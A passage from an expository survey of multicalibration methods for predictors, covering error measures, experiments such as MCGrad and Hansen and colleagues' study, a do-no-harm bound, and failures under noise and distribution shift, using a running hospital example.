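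The alternative is to measure the distance to calibration in each group separately, multiply it by the group's share of the population and take the largest result. This measure changes only slightly when a does, so small errors in the estimated rates have little effect on it. But in the same example it is about a/3, which is close to zero, while the nearest perfect predictor is still 0.3 away. Derhake and colleagues prove that a predictor can score ε on this measure even when every predictor that scores half as much is far away. A low score therefore doesn't mean that a small adjustment would remove the remaining error.

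The measure they propose, which passes both tests, is the distance to the nearest predictor that is calibrated in every group and in every intersection of groups. It equals the sum of the distances to calibration in the separate cells, weighted by the size of each cell. The hospital could estimate it with its four cells, but with k groups there may be nearly 2ᵏ cells, and the number of cases needed can then grow exponentially. In the paper's example, a predictor gives 0.5 to every kind of patient. Either that is right for all of them, or half the kinds always have the event and the other half never do. The two situations can't be told apart until the data include two patients of the same kind, which with 40 groups takes on the order of a million patients.

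Guy, Haimovich and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring multi-calibration*, use a more practical measure for a list of named groups. They sort a group's cases by score, keep a running total of outcome minus score, and divide it by the number of cases. The gap between the highest and lowest points of this total is the Kuiper statistic. It equals the largest net error over any range of scores, so nobody has to choose a width for the ranges in advance.

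The measure then weights each group's statistic by how reliable it is. In a sample of 10,000 patients who all score about 0.475, a perfectly calibrated group of 100 would have a statistic of about 0.08 by chance. Without weights, that could exceed a real error of 0.07 among the 5,000 patients over 65. The measure divides each statistic by its standard deviation under perfect calibration and rescales the result so that the whole population has a weight of 1. The group of 100 then has a weight of 0.1 and the over-65s a weight of 0.71, so their weighted statistics are 0.008 and 0.05. The final figure is the largest weighted statistic in any group. In experiments on two public data sets, the measure was noisy without the weights.

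When nobody has supplied a list of groups, Guy and colleagues generate groups at random. They pick a recorded feature, split the patients at its median, keep one half at random, and repeat this until about ten patients are left. The set of patients at each stage becomes a group. This takes little computation, but it samples the possible groups without searching for the worst one, so a regulator who uses it can catch widespread errors but miss one confined to a rare combination of features.

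## What experiments and deployments have measured

A predictor's owner who can measure multicalibration error can check whether a correction lowers it and whether ordinary training would have done the same. Each patch in a correction lowers squared error, which training often minimizes too, so training that lowers squared error far enough should leave few patches to make.

Błasiok and colleagues (2024) made this precise in *Loss Minimization Yields Multicalibration for Large Neural Networks*. Suppose a neural network of k units can recognise each group on the list, and let L(n) be the lowest squared error that any network of n units can reach. In outline, the argument has four steps:

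1. Suppose the best network of n units violates a constraint by more than α. One patch would then lower its squared error by more than α².
2. A larger network can include that patch. It needs the original n units, k units to recognise the group and a few more, say c, to check the score and add the shift. L(n + k + c) is therefore below L(n) − α².
3. The squared error lies between 0 and 1, so as the size grows in steps of k + c, such a fall can happen at most 1/α² times.
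4. There are k + c different sequences of sizes with this step, so at most (k + c)/α² sizes can fail.

With α = 0.05 and k + c = 100, the best network of each size satisfies every constraint to within 0.05, except at no more than 40,000 sizes.

The theorem assumes that training finds the best network of its size for the whole population. Real training uses only a sample and may stop far from the best network. *Augmented Feature Boosting for Multicalibration* points out that the theorem also doesn't specify how complicated the groups can be for a given network.

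### Forty thousand corrections on tabular data

Hansen, Devic and colleagues (2024), in *When is Multicalibration Post-Processing Necessary?*, tested how well ordinary training does in practice and how much a correction adds. They used five tabular data sets:

- ACS Income: the incomes of about 196,000 Californians
- HMDA: 114,000 mortgage applications in Texas
- Bank Marketing: 45,000 sales calls by a Portuguese bank
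- Credit Default: 30,000 Taiwanese credit card customers
- MEPS: 11,000 records of how often American households sought medical care

Each data set had roughly 10 to 20 overlapping groups, such as Black women or married people over 60. Every group made up at least 0.5% of the data.

They trained more than 1,000 models of six types and ran multicalibration algorithms on them more than 40,000 times. They set aside 20% of each data set for validation and 20% for the final test. They tried nine ways of dividing the remaining 60% between training the model and correcting it, from using all of it for training to using all of it for correction. For each type of model and each algorithm, they chose the division and settings with the lowest worst-group calibration error on the validation data.

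Hansen and colleagues compared the original algorithm, by Hébert-Johnson and colleagues, and six game-based versions, by Haghtalab and colleagues, with three older methods that ignore groups. Platt scaling fits an S-shaped curve that turns old scores into new ones, and temperature scaling divides the log-odds of every score by one number. Isotonic regression fits the best curve that never falls, so a case with a higher old score can't get a lower new one.

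The table gives worst-group errors on MEPS, where the task was to predict whether a household would make at least ten medical visits. Errors are measured with a smoothed version of the ECE that doesn't require fixed score ranges. Unlike the definition of Collina and colleagues, this measure doesn't scale down the error for small groups.

| Model | Uncorrected | Original algorithm | Best game-based version | Isotonic regression |
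|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 0.086 | 0.104 | 0.076 | 0.089 |
| Random forest | 0.083 | 0.104 | 0.101 | 0.084 |
| Logistic regression | 0.083 | 0.104 | 0.090 | 0.097 |
| Support vector machine | 0.186 | 0.104 | 0.155 | 0.218 |
| Decision tree | 0.166 | 0.104 | 0.155 | 0.186 |
| Naive Bayes | 0.287 | 0.104 | 0.155 | 0.122 |

The first three models were fairly well calibrated from the start, and neither kind of multicalibration algorithm improved them by more than the variation between runs. The other three improved a lot. The support vector machine was at an artificial disadvantage because the experiment treated its yes-or-no answers as probabilities of 1 and 0.

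Isotonic regression achieved most of the improvement for naive Bayes on MEPS, but it made the support vector machine and the decision tree worse. On Credit Default, it lowered the support vector machine's worst-group error from 0.118 to 0.040, while the original algorithm lowered it to 0.049. Hansen and colleagues recommend trying isotonic regression first because it needs no tuning and runs quickly.

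### Why six models got the same result

On MEPS, the original algorithm gave six different models exactly the same worst-group error (0.104) and accuracy (83.5%). The results should have differed, and the likely cause is the division that left no data for training. In that case the experiment used a base predictor that scored every case 0.5. The algorithm then had only the group memberships to work with, so it built the same predictor whichever type of model it was supposed to correct.

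Hansen and colleagues don't say that this division did best on MEPS, but the accuracy is consistent with that, since answering "no" for every household would be right 83.1% of the time. About 25 of the 30 combinations of data set and model have repeated or nearly repeated results, each time with an accuracy close to that of giving everyone the same answer.

If this explanation is right, the results reported for the neural network on MEPS after correction come from a predictor that never used the network. The rise in worst-group error from 0.086 to 0.104 and the fall in accuracy from 86.4% to 83.5% would then not measure the effect of correcting the network.

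The selection rule ignores accuracy, so it favours predictors with few distinct scores, which are easy to calibrate. On Credit Default, the chosen predictor had a lower worst-group error than the neural network (0.049 versus 0.061) but also a lower accuracy (78.1% versus 81.9%). Answering "no" for everyone would have been 77.9% accurate.

The result still counts against the original algorithm, since every real correction of the network must have had a higher worst-group error on the validation data. But it is little evidence of how much a real correction lowers accuracy. In a separate experiment, the network was trained on all the training data and then corrected using the same data. The correction slightly lowered both the worst-group error, from 0.100 to 0.096, and the accuracy, from 86.5% to 86.2%.

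The mortgage data show a clearer trade-off. The neural network's worst-group error was lowest when 40% of the training data went to the calibration set, but its accuracy was highest when only 10% did. Accuracy was about two percentage points lower at 40% than at 10%.

Reusing the training data avoids this choice, with mixed results. On the mortgage data, the original algorithm lowered the network's worst-group error from 0.080 to 0.050, and accuracy rose slightly. For the random forest on MEPS, worst-group error rose from 0.082 to 0.221. A forest can fit its training cases almost perfectly, so its errors on them are a poor guide to its errors on new cases.

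### How much of the measured error is noise

Some of the worst-group errors are about as large as chance alone would produce. The smallest group in Credit Default, married people over 60, has 225 members, of whom about 45 would be in the test set. Their default rate is 27%. In a random sample of 45, the observed rate typically differs from the true one by about 0.05, so even a perfect predictor would appear to have an error of about that size. The neural network's worst-group error was 0.061, which leaves little for a correction to remove.

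Hansen and colleagues repeated each experiment with different training and validation data but always used the same test set, so the reported variation between runs doesn't include noise from sampling the test set.

The choice of error measure can also change the conclusion. For the decision tree on MEPS, the best game-based version lowered the worst-group error from 0.261 to 0.156 when measured with ten equal score ranges. With the smoothed measure, the error fell only from 0.166 to 0.155. The two measures agreed much more closely on large groups, and on data sets with more than 100,000 cases, the method that scored best on one almost always scored best on the other.

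### Images and text

Correction helped more often on images and text. Hansen and colleagues ran six experiments on four data sets, each with about 200,000 to 456,000 cases, using models of up to 90 million parameters. They always trained the model on at least 60% of the training data, so these results describe corrected models.

The original algorithm lowered the worst-group error in five of the six experiments. The largest improvement was for a vision transformer, a type of neural network for images, used to detect tumours in pictures of lymph node tissue from the Camelyon17 data set. The groups were hospitals and individual tissue slides. The worst-group error fell from 0.07 to 0.02, with almost no loss of accuracy.

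The Camelyon17 benchmark normally tests models on hospitals that supplied no training data. Hansen and colleagues instead shuffled all the images before dividing them, so the calibration and test sets came from the same hospitals. Their result therefore doesn't show that a correction fitted at some hospitals would work at another.

Isotonic regression improved the worst-group error in four of the six experiments. For a language model that detects toxic comments, it lowered the error from 0.060 to 0.032, while the original algorithm lowered it to 0.043. For a network that judges whether Amazon reviews are positive, isotonic regression lowered the error from 0.094 to 0.078, while the original algorithm lowered it to 0.047. But the original algorithm also reduced the network's accuracy from 86.7% to 84.8%, compared with 86.3% after isotonic regression.

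A full search for good settings took one to two hours for a single tabular model with a calibration set of 100,000 cases, and longer for the larger models. The best settings varied by data set and model, and many settings gave no improvement over the uncorrected model.

### MCGrad on public data

Tax and colleagues tested MCGrad, their method based on boosted trees, on 11 data sets. Five were the tabular data sets that Hansen and colleagues had used, and the other six were census data sets of 0.6 to 3.2 million people each. The base predictor was always a logistic regression.

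MCGrad was compared with isotonic regression, with the original algorithm, and with a method Jin and colleagues published in 2025. Jin's method fits a single round of boosted trees, each at most two splits deep, and takes membership in the named groups as an input. MCGrad received only the features that define the groups.

The error measure was a version of Guy and colleagues' measure that expresses the worst group's error in standard deviations. The table shows the average reduction in this error across the data sets, both for groups the experimenters named and for a much larger set of groups that a program generated from combinations of features. The last column shows the change in the area under the precision-recall curve, which measures how well the scores rank cases with the event above those without it.

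| Method | Error reduction, generated groups | Error reduction, named groups | Change in precision-recall area |
|---|---|---|---|
| MCGrad | 56.1% | 54% | +8.1% |
| Jin and colleagues | 11.9% | 51% | +0.8% |
| Isotonic regression | 9.6% | 16% | −1% |
| Original algorithm | 1.4% | 36% | −5% |

MCGrad had a large lead on groups that nobody had named. But on the named groups, it was barely ahead of Jin's method on average and came first on only five of the 11 data sets.

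The 1.4% figure for the original algorithm is an unweighted average of the percentage changes in error on each data set, including four where the error increased. Averaging the errors first and then comparing the averages gives a reduction of 11%.

MCGrad's own results ranged from a 93% reduction in measured error on a census employment task with 3.2 million people to 4% on Credit Default and 2.8% on MEPS. The measure partly explains this range, because it reflects the strength of the evidence for an error as well as the error's size. For scores near 0.5, a net error of 0.01 equals 2 standard deviations in a group of 10,000 people but 20 in a group of a million. MEPS had little detectable error to remove, since the uncorrected logistic regression scored only 3.9 and a single perfectly calibrated group would average about 1.6.

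Tax and colleagues also removed parts of MCGrad to see which ones mattered. When they limited it to one round, the error more than doubled on six data sets. On four of the large census tasks, the best number of rounds was between 20 and 35. Omitting the step that rescales the log-odds after each round raised the error by 9% on average. Weakening the safeguard against extreme scores had little effect except on the largest data set.

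MCGrad was also much faster with many groups. With 1,000, it took about 20 microseconds to correct one score, compared with about 1,300 for Jin's method and 5,000 for the original algorithm. Its time doesn't depend on the number of groups because it never receives a list of them. The original algorithm's 5 milliseconds wouldn't matter to a hospital that scores patients once a day, but it can be too slow for a website that scores items while a page loads.

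### MCGrad in production

Meta has used MCGrad on hundreds of models, which together produce more than a million corrected predictions per second. Tax and colleagues ran live tests on 27 models on a platform called Looper. The existing models were boosted trees with Platt scaling, and each test compared one of them with a version that used MCGrad instead. The MCGrad version did significantly better in 24 of the 27 tests and replaced the existing model in those cases.

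These wins are strong evidence that MCGrad improved the models, but weaker evidence that it reduced group errors. The tests used the performance measure each model's owner had chosen, and Tax and colleagues don't report group errors for them. Platt scaling normally leaves the order of the scores unchanged, so it can't improve the precision-recall area. MCGrad can improve it because it trains additional trees on the features. For the four models with exact figures, this area rose by between 1.4% and 33.4%. Retraining the original model with more trees might have achieved some of the same gain, but the tests didn't include that option.

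On a second platform, Tax and colleagues evaluated production models with and without MCGrad on test data, in two separate periods. The table ranks the models separately for each measure. Improvements are negative changes for log loss and ECE, and positive changes for the area under the precision-recall curve.

| | Log loss | Precision-recall area | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| **First period, 120 models** | | | |
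| Best tenth, at least this good | −26.5% | +3.6% | −93.9% |
| Median | −1.4% | +0.3% | −53.8% |
| Worst tenth, at least this bad | +0.02% | −2.1% | +7.6% |
| **Second period, 65 models** | | | |
| Best tenth, at least this good | −16.3% | +6.3% | −90.8% |
| Median | −0.9% | +0.1% | −58.2% |
| Worst tenth, at least this bad | +1.8% | −4.9% | +26.2% |

Overall calibration improved for 86% of the models in both periods, usually by a lot. Ranking typically improved very little. In the worst tenth of models, the area under the precision-recall curve fell by at least 2.1% in the first period and 4.9% in the second, and expected calibration error rose by at least 7.6% and 26.2%, respectively.

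MCGrad's early stopping is supposed to prevent such losses, and on the public data sets MCGrad never made the base predictor worse. Tax and colleagues examined some of the production failures and traced most to mistakes engineers had made in setting up the data. In some of these failures, the training and test data clearly came from different populations. Early stopping can't detect that, because the held-out cases come from the training data. An owner therefore needs to check the corrected model on recent cases from the population it will be used on.

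### Why the two studies disagree

Hansen and colleagues found that isotonic regression is often about as good as multicalibration algorithms, and that a predictor's owners may have to give up accuracy to reduce group errors. Tax and colleagues say their results contradict both findings. Several differences between the studies explain much of the conflict.

The base predictors differed in how well they could capture combinations of features. Logistic regression adds up a separate contribution from each feature, so unless someone supplies the combinations, it can miss cases like the hospital's, where age and clinic together raise the risk far more than their separate effects suggest. A neural network or random forest can learn such combinations during training, which leaves less error for a correction to remove.

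Hansen and colleagues' results for logistic regression look much more like those of Tax and colleagues. The original algorithm lowered the model's worst-group error from 0.063 to 0.037 on ACS Income and from 0.101 to 0.040 on the mortgage data, and accuracy rose slightly on both. Isotonic regression left errors of 0.066 and 0.087, respectively. With a second list of groups for the mortgage data, the original algorithm lowered the error from 0.168 to 0.026 and raised accuracy from 82.7% to 86.2%.

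Isotonic regression can't repair errors of this kind because it uses only the score. Two patients with the same score before the correction still have the same score afterwards, even if one is at much greater risk. The method works well when a model is too confident or too cautious in the same way for every group.

Six data sets in the later study also had more people (between 0.6 and 3.2 million) than the largest tabular data set in the earlier one (about 196,000). On the two smallest data sets that both studies used, MCGrad brought almost no improvement, which is consistent with what Hansen and colleagues found for neural networks on those data sets.

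The studies also chose their settings in different ways. Hansen and colleagues tried several tolerances for the original algorithm and kept the one with the lowest worst-group calibration error on validation data, which they consider equivalent to early stopping. This criterion could favor a correction that reduced accuracy. MCGrad stops according to log loss, which rises if the scores become less informative.

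Some of MCGrad's advantage may come from tuning. Tax and colleagues chose its default settings by testing many combinations on 35 of Meta's data sets, while Jin's method ran with the general defaults of the tree-fitting software.

In both studies, the original algorithm often failed to help and sometimes did harm. The studies agree about it more than they seem to, because the earlier one didn't test MCGrad, which appeared a year later. They still disagree about isotonic regression. In the later study, isotonic regression reduced the error on the named groups by less than half as much as the original algorithm did.

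### Whether tree-based methods need less data

MCGrad's results might suggest that boosting with the current score as a feature needs fewer labelled cases than patching one range at a time. *Augmented Feature Boosting for Multicalibration* shows that theory doesn't yet support this. If d measures the richness of the predictors that the method can produce after all its rounds, the number of cases needed to measure their errors to within ε is about

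d/ε².

Here d grows as ε shrinks, because a smaller target error requires more rounds and updates that can single out narrower ranges of scores. The number of cases needed therefore rises faster than the plain calibration rate that this formula resembles. The total doesn't necessarily improve on earlier boosting methods, which need at least about ε⁻⁴ cases, or 160,000 at ε = 0.05. Dividing scores into ranges still adds to the number of cases needed, but now through the trees instead of the repair loop.

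Existing guarantees for these methods also differ in whether they limit the average error across groups or the error in the worst group. The same paper describes later work by Haimovich and colleagues, which proves that MCGrad's approach gives a small average error over a list of groups. An average of 0.001 over 100 groups would still allow one group to have an error of 0.1. *Augmented Feature Boosting for Multicalibration* guarantees a limit on the error in the worst group, provided that the trees fit well enough. Jin's method does too, if more trees of the same kind could lower the squared error only slightly further.

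### Adding synthetic cases instead

A calibration set takes labelled cases away from training, which is most harmful for small groups. Data augmentation instead adds artificial cases to the training data. A common method, Mixup, blends two random cases and their outcomes. For example, combining 70% of a 70-year-old patient who had the event with 30% of a 50-year-old who didn't gives a 64-year-old with an outcome of 0.7. Fair Mixup blends members of a group with non-members and adds a penalty during training when the model treats the two differently.

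*Who's the (Multi-)Fairest of Them ALL* (Halevy, Hou and Badrinath, 2025) compared these methods with multicalibration on 80 tasks. Each task was to predict either employment or above-median income in one of the ten most populous US states in one of four years. The groups combined race and disability. A task had up to 81 groups, and as many as 55 of them were each smaller than 0.25% of the population. In the employment tasks, the smallest group had about 29 members on average.

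All the models were neural networks. The methods with correction held back 25% of the training data as a calibration set. Each score in the table is the average of two percentages: the gain in balanced accuracy, which gives equal weight to cases with and without the event, and the reduction in the largest calibration gap in any group. Both percentages are relative to an ordinary network trained on all the data.

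| Method | Employment, all groups | Employment, disabled people only | Income, all groups | Income, disabled people only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixup | +2.9 | −23.2 | +1.2 | +3.2 |
| Fair Mixup, equal average scores | −3.4 | +3.8 | −3.3 | −10.1 |
| Correction | +8.3 | −15.3 | +9.9 | −17.8 |
| Mixup and correction | +10.4 | −29.3 | +11.6 | −11.4 |

Balanced accuracy never improved on average, though it fell by at most 1.25%, so the positive scores come from smaller calibration gaps. A score of 10 means the largest gap shrank by about a fifth. Correction therefore helped neural networks on tabular data when there were many groups, whereas Hansen and colleagues had found little benefit on such data. The groups here were more numerous and often much smaller than in their study, and the network had larger errors for them.

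Mixup was less effective than correction when there were many groups, but combining the two usually worked best. Fair Mixup helped only on the employment tasks with a single group, the kind of problem it was designed for. Halevy and colleagues suspect that its balanced training batches partly explain its weaker results elsewhere, because they limit how many majority cases the network sees. An ordinary network trained on balanced batches, with no artificial cases, also did worse than the baseline in nearly every setting.

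When disabled people were the only group, correction increased the largest gap by about a third. Halevy and colleagues suggest that the network was already much better calibrated for this large and varied group than for the small racial groups, so a fixed shift for everyone in a score range could easily do harm. Their version of the correction may have added to the problem, because it stored one total shift for each group and range and chose the shift for a new case from the base predictor's score, instead of replaying the patches in order.

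## How a correction can worsen what it was not told to protect

A correction can make predictions worse for a group, as Halevy and colleagues found for disabled people, even though every patch is guaranteed to lower the squared error averaged over all cases. Errors can grow for some people if they shrink more for others. The guarantee assumes that the measured gap is close to the true one and that new cases come from the same population as the calibration set.

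### A limit on the harm to audited groups

Kim and colleagues prove a "do no harm" theorem for Multiaccuracy Boost, which limits the damage in each group separately. It concerns the yes-or-no answers that result from rounding scores at 0.5. Let er_S be the share of wrong answers in a group S, f₀ the base predictor and f the corrected one. Then

er_S(f) ≤ 3 · er_S(f₀) + 4β.

The theorem requires S to make up at least a fraction γ of the population and the tolerance α to be at most βγ. The auditor must also test S for both scores that are too high and ones that are too low. For a group with 10% of the population, a tolerance of 0.001 gives β = 0.01. If 2% of the group's answers were wrong before the correction, at most 10% are wrong afterwards.

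The proof uses the method's separate audits of cases that the base predictor scored above 0.5 and cases that it scored at or below 0.5. For the members of S who scored above 0.5, the argument is as follows:

1. The base predictor answers "yes" for all of them, so its wrong answers are the cases without the event. Call their share τ.
2. After the correction, the average of y − f among these members is at most some small number b, because the audit found nothing larger.
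3. Each event that now scores below 0.5 pushes this average up by at least ½ of its share, and the cases without the event can pull it down by at most τ. The share of newly missed events is therefore at most 2(τ + b).
4. The cases without the event may all still get a "yes", which adds τ. The total share of wrong answers is at most 3τ + 2b.

The same reasoning applies to the other members of S, and combining the two parts gives the theorem. One audit of the whole group would not be enough, because new missed events in one part could cancel new false alarms in the other.

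The bound is useful only if the base predictor is nearly always right. If a third of its answers are wrong, the theorem allows every answer to be wrong after the correction. The hospital's base predictor answers "no" for everyone and is wrong for 47.5% of patients, so the theorem gives it no protection. Kim and colleagues call the bound very pessimistic and don't expect errors to rise in practice.

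In one of the paper's experiments, a network classified people in photographs by gender, and 79% of the people were men. The auditor did not receive anyone's gender or race. The correction lowered the error for women from 23.1% to 11.3% but raised it for men from 0.7% to 3.2%. The paper reports that the overall error fell from 5.4% to 4.1%, though the figures for women and men imply that it fell only to 4.9%. Retraining the network's last two layers on the same data did equally well for women and raised the error for men only to 1.9%.

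On a smaller collection, the error for men rose from 0.4% to 1.8%, but only from one misclassified man to four. On income data and partly simulated disease data, the error fell in every group the paper reports.

### Groups that nobody listed

The theorem doesn't cover groups the auditor never tests. Suppose the hospital's list contains only patients over 65. One patch raises their scores from 0.475 to 0.65, their true average, and the algorithm stops. The last column assumes the hospital offers a follow-up visit to anyone who scores above 0.5.

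| Patients (a quarter each) | True event rate | Score before | Score after | Visit before → after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither over 65 nor at the north clinic | 0.2 | 0.475 | 0.475 | No → no |
| Over 65 only | 0.4 | 0.475 | 0.65 | No → yes |
| North clinic only | 0.4 | 0.475 | 0.475 | No → no |
| Both | 0.9 | 0.475 | 0.65 | No → yes |

This was also the first patch in the earlier example. It brings the scores closer to the truth on average, but the score for patients over 65 who are not at the north clinic goes from 0.075 too high to 0.25 too high. A later patch repaired this damage when the list included all three groups, but no later patch repairs it with the shorter list.

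A short calculation shows who loses from a patch. Suppose the patch adds D to every score in a slice, and a subgroup T of that slice needed a shift of d. The squared error in T changes by

(D − d)² − d² = D · (D − 2d).

If a correction shifts predictions by a positive amount D, a subgroup's squared error rises when the shift it needed, d, is less than D/2. This includes any subgroup that needed a shift in the other direction. Here D is 0.175 and d is −0.075, so the squared error rises by 0.057.

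A patch can also make scores less accurate for people who belong to no special group, if the list includes the whole population. Suppose the hospital adds all its patients to the list as one group. After the first patch, only younger patients still score 0.475, and their event rate is 0.3, so the next patch lowers their scores to 0.3. The younger patients at the north clinic have a true rate of 0.4, so their score was 0.075 too high and is now 0.1 too low.

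The known safeguard is to list more groups to protect, or to use an auditor that can find groups by itself. Both approaches work only if the records contain something that identifies the group. In simulations by Ye and Li, outcomes depended partly on gender and ethnicity. When the auditor had no data on either, the average bias in these groups barely changed, even if the auditor used decision trees.

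Photographs are different, because they show a person's gender and skin colour without a label. The format in which the auditor receives them may also matter. On their smaller collection, Kim and colleagues lowered the error for dark-skinned women from 39.8% to 12.5% using a general-purpose summary of each image. The error was 17.0% when they used the second-to-last layer of the gender classifier, which may have discarded details irrelevant to classifying gender. The test set had only about 90 dark-skinned women, so the two results differ by about four people.

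Rothblum and Yona point out that a decision-maker who wants to discriminate against a group could exploit this dependence on the records by deleting the features that define the group. The predictor would still pass every test on the list. The choice of features and groups therefore needs its own review.

In Ye and Li's simulations, a wider list with more groups and narrower score ranges improved calibration but could slightly raise the overall error, especially when it split the data into many small cells. Ordinary boosting, which only minimizes the overall error, reached a lower error than multicalibration. Both did at least as well as the uncorrected model.

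### Small changes in score, large changes in treatment

A threshold can turn a moderate change in score into a complete change in treatment. In the table, patients over 65 who are not at the north clinic have the same risk, 0.4, as north clinic patients who are 65 or younger. Before the correction, neither group gets a visit. Afterwards, only the older of the two groups does.

Across the whole hospital, the share of wrong decisions falls from 47.5% to 32.5%, if a visit counts as right when the patient would have had the event. Among patients who are only over 65, the share rises from 40% to 60%.

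Decisions can get worse even for a group whose scores become more accurate. Suppose a group's true rate is 0.45 and a patch moves its score from 0.3 to 0.55. The new score is closer to the true rate, but it crosses the hospital's decision threshold, so the hospital now makes the wrong decision for 55% of the group instead of 45%.

Before using a correction, the hospital can identify the patients whose decision would change and compare their outcomes across every recorded feature. In the example, it would find that 90% of those at the north clinic had the event, compared with 40% of the others, which is a reason to add a constraint for that clinic. This check needs enough labelled patients on each side of the comparison. It also has to match the threshold in use. The do-no-harm theorem assumes a threshold of 0.5, so if the hospital offered visits above 0.25, it would have to split its audits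 there. The same proof then gives a bound with 5 times the original error instead of 3 times.

### Patches that fit noise

An audit measures each gap on a limited number of cases. Among 25 patients with a true event rate of 0.5, the observed rate typically differs from 0.5 by about 0.1. If the tolerance is 0.1, about a third of perfectly scored slices like this one will appear to need a patch. An audit of thirty such slices would find about ten false violations.

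Suppose the scores in a slice are correct and the measured gap e is noise. A patch then lowers the squared error on the calibration set by me², where m is the slice's share of the cases, and raises the true squared error by the same amount, so the algorithm appears to make progress while the predictor gets worse. Early rounds usually repair real errors, which are larger than the noise. Once those are gone, most remaining gaps are noise, and new chance gaps keep appearing because patches move cases between slices. With 400 patients in each slice, the typical error in a measured gap would be 0.025, and a false gap of 0.1 would be very rare.

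Methods that use trees have the same problem. Tax and colleagues note that after T rounds of M trees each, their predictor is at least as flexible as a single model with T · M trees, so 20 rounds of 100 trees can fit as much noise as a single model with 2,000 trees.

The usual safeguard is to stop the correction early. In Ye and Li's simulations, the best stopping point depended on the sum of the step sizes, so halving the step size roughly doubled the best number of rounds. With more data, it was safe to continue for longer. Cross-validation, which fits the correction on two thirds of the data, measures the error on the rest, and repeats this for each third, chose the stopping point well throughout. Stopping when the error on a separate set had not improved for several rounds did slightly worse, because the separate set uses up data.

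A simple auditor can be riskier than a more complex one. When Ye and Li's auditor had no information about groups and could only shift all scores in a range by the same amount, the overall error tended to rise after a few rounds. When the auditor used trees or explicit groups, the error generally stayed level or fell.

Early stopping usually relies on the average error over everyone, which can hide damage to a small group. If the squared error rises by 0.05 in a group that makes up 1% of the population, the average rises by only 0.0005, and a similarly small improvement elsewhere can cancel it. The owner can measure the held-out error in each group instead, but that measurement is noisiest for the small groups, which need it most.

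Kim and colleagues assume in their theory that each round uses fresh data, which would prevent the algorithm from reusing old noise. For a typical starting error and a tolerance of 0.1, their proof allows about 1,100 rounds, each with its own sample, while their experiments took between 5 and 50. Ye and Li give conditions under which one reused sample is enough, and its required size then grows only with the logarithm of the number of rounds.

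### Parity corrections on small data sets

Corrections that aim at equal error rates can overfit too. *Blackbox Post-Processing for Multiclass Fairness* (Putzel and Lee, 2022) tests one for predictors with several possible answers. For each group and each original answer, the method fits a probability for each possible final answer. With five possible answers and two groups, there are 5 × 5 × 2 = 50 probabilities. The method chooses them so that people with the same true outcome get each answer equally often in both groups.

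Disparity here means the average difference between groups in how often the predictor gives each answer for each true outcome. On the data used for fitting, the correction eliminated this disparity in all four data sets and lowered accuracy by at most five percentage points. Putzel and Lee then fitted the correction on 80% of each data set and tested it on the remaining 20%, repeating this with a different 20% held out each time.

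| Data set (cases) | Fitted probabilities | Accuracy: original → corrected, same data → corrected, new data | Disparity: original → corrected, new data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bar exam results (22,406) | 18 | 88% → 88% → 83% | 0.11 → 0.01 |
| Parkinson's severity (5,875) | 18 | 93% → 91% → 82% | 0.04 → 0.05 |
| Cannabis use (1,885) | 18 | 74% → 71% → 61% | 0.07 → 0.16 |
| Weight category (1,490) | 50 | 78% → 73% → 41% | 0.05 → 0.07 |

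On three of the four data sets, the correction made predictions both less accurate and less equal. Putzel and Lee suspect that small samples or rare outcomes caused the collapse on the weight data. Fitting the probabilities requires estimating how often the original predictor makes each kind of mistake in each group. The weight data contain only about 260 mistakes for fitting, spread over 40 kinds, an average of six or seven per kind.

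Sampling noise may not be the whole explanation. The Parkinson's data had about 4,700 cases for fitting 18 probabilities, which would normally be plenty, but accuracy fell by nine points more on new data than on the data used for fitting. Putzel and Lee describe the test as preliminary.

They also made 936 corrections on simulated data. When the method minimized the overall number of mistakes, it stopped predicting at least one outcome altogether in 30% of cases with three groups. Giving rare combinations of group and outcome more weight reduced this to 0.2% but lowered overall accuracy.

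Later results are more encouraging, at least for larger data sets. Cruz and Hardt found corrections competitive on data sets of at least 49,000 rows. *Group Fairness Meets the Black Box* (2025) applies parity corrections to closed language models on five data sets. Its method uses the estimated probability of every combination of group and answer, which contains more information than the predicted answer alone. For a task with many possible answers, it requires only that groups have equal rates of correct answers for each true outcome, partly to save computing time. An owner with little data could relax the requirement in the same way to have fewer quantities to estimate, but the groups could then differ in other kinds of mistake.

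### When different people appear

A correction can also fail because the population changes after the hospital fits it. One such change is covariate shift, in which only the mix of patients changes and each kind of patient has the same risk as before. A multicalibrated predictor can withstand this shift if its groups capture the change.

Suppose patients over 65 rise from 50% to 80% of the hospital's patients. An average over the new population equals an average over the old one in which each older patient counts 1.6 times and each younger patient 0.4 times. These weights are 0.4 for everyone plus another 1.2 for the over-65s. If the average error is at most α for the whole hospital and for the over-65s, counting each group by its share of the population, the error in the new population is at most

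0.4α + 1.2α = 1.6α.

A change that the groups don't capture can do much more damage. The predictor whose list contains only the hospital and the over-65s gives younger patients 0.3 and older ones 0.65. If the north clinic's share rises from 50% to 80% in both age groups, the event rate becomes 0.36 among younger patients and 0.8 among older ones, so the scores are too low by 0.06 and 0.15. If the list had included the north clinic, every score would equal the true rate, and no change in the mix of these patients could make the scores wrong.

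Ye and Li prove a more general bound. Like Deng and colleagues' guarantee for a second hospital, it grows with the mismatch between the right weights and the nearest weights the correction covers, and the owner doesn't need to know the right weights in advance. When the mix changed in complicated ways in their simulations, corrections with trees reduced errors much more than corrections with constants or straight lines did. Trees are therefore a safer choice when nobody knows which change to expect. But no auditor can prepare for patients absent from the calibration set, such as children at a hospital that has treated only adults.

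Wu, Cui and colleagues (2024) prove a stronger result in *Bridging Multicalibration and Out-of-distribution Generalization Beyond Covariate Shift*. If the class of groups is rich enough, a multicalibrated predictor has nearly the lowest possible squared error in every new mix of patients. This explains why the approach can work, but the theorem requires too much precision to certify a real predictor. To guarantee that a predictor with ten scores is within 0.15 of the best squared error, the proof requires an average squared calibration error of about 6 × 10⁻¹³.

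The same idea can help estimate how much a treatment benefits different patients. *Multi-CATE* (2024) uses multiaccuracy to make such estimates robust to unknown changes in the mix of patients. The paper leaves reducing the variance of the estimates to future work, so the extra robustness may come with less precision.

### When the same people have different outcomes

Multicalibration does not protect against a change in the risk itself. Suppose a new treatment lowers the event rate for patients over 65 at the north clinic from 0.9 to 0.45. The mix of patients stays the same, so no weighting of the old data can represent the change. Even a predictor that exactly matched the true probabilities before the treatment now overestimates the risk for these patients by 0.45.

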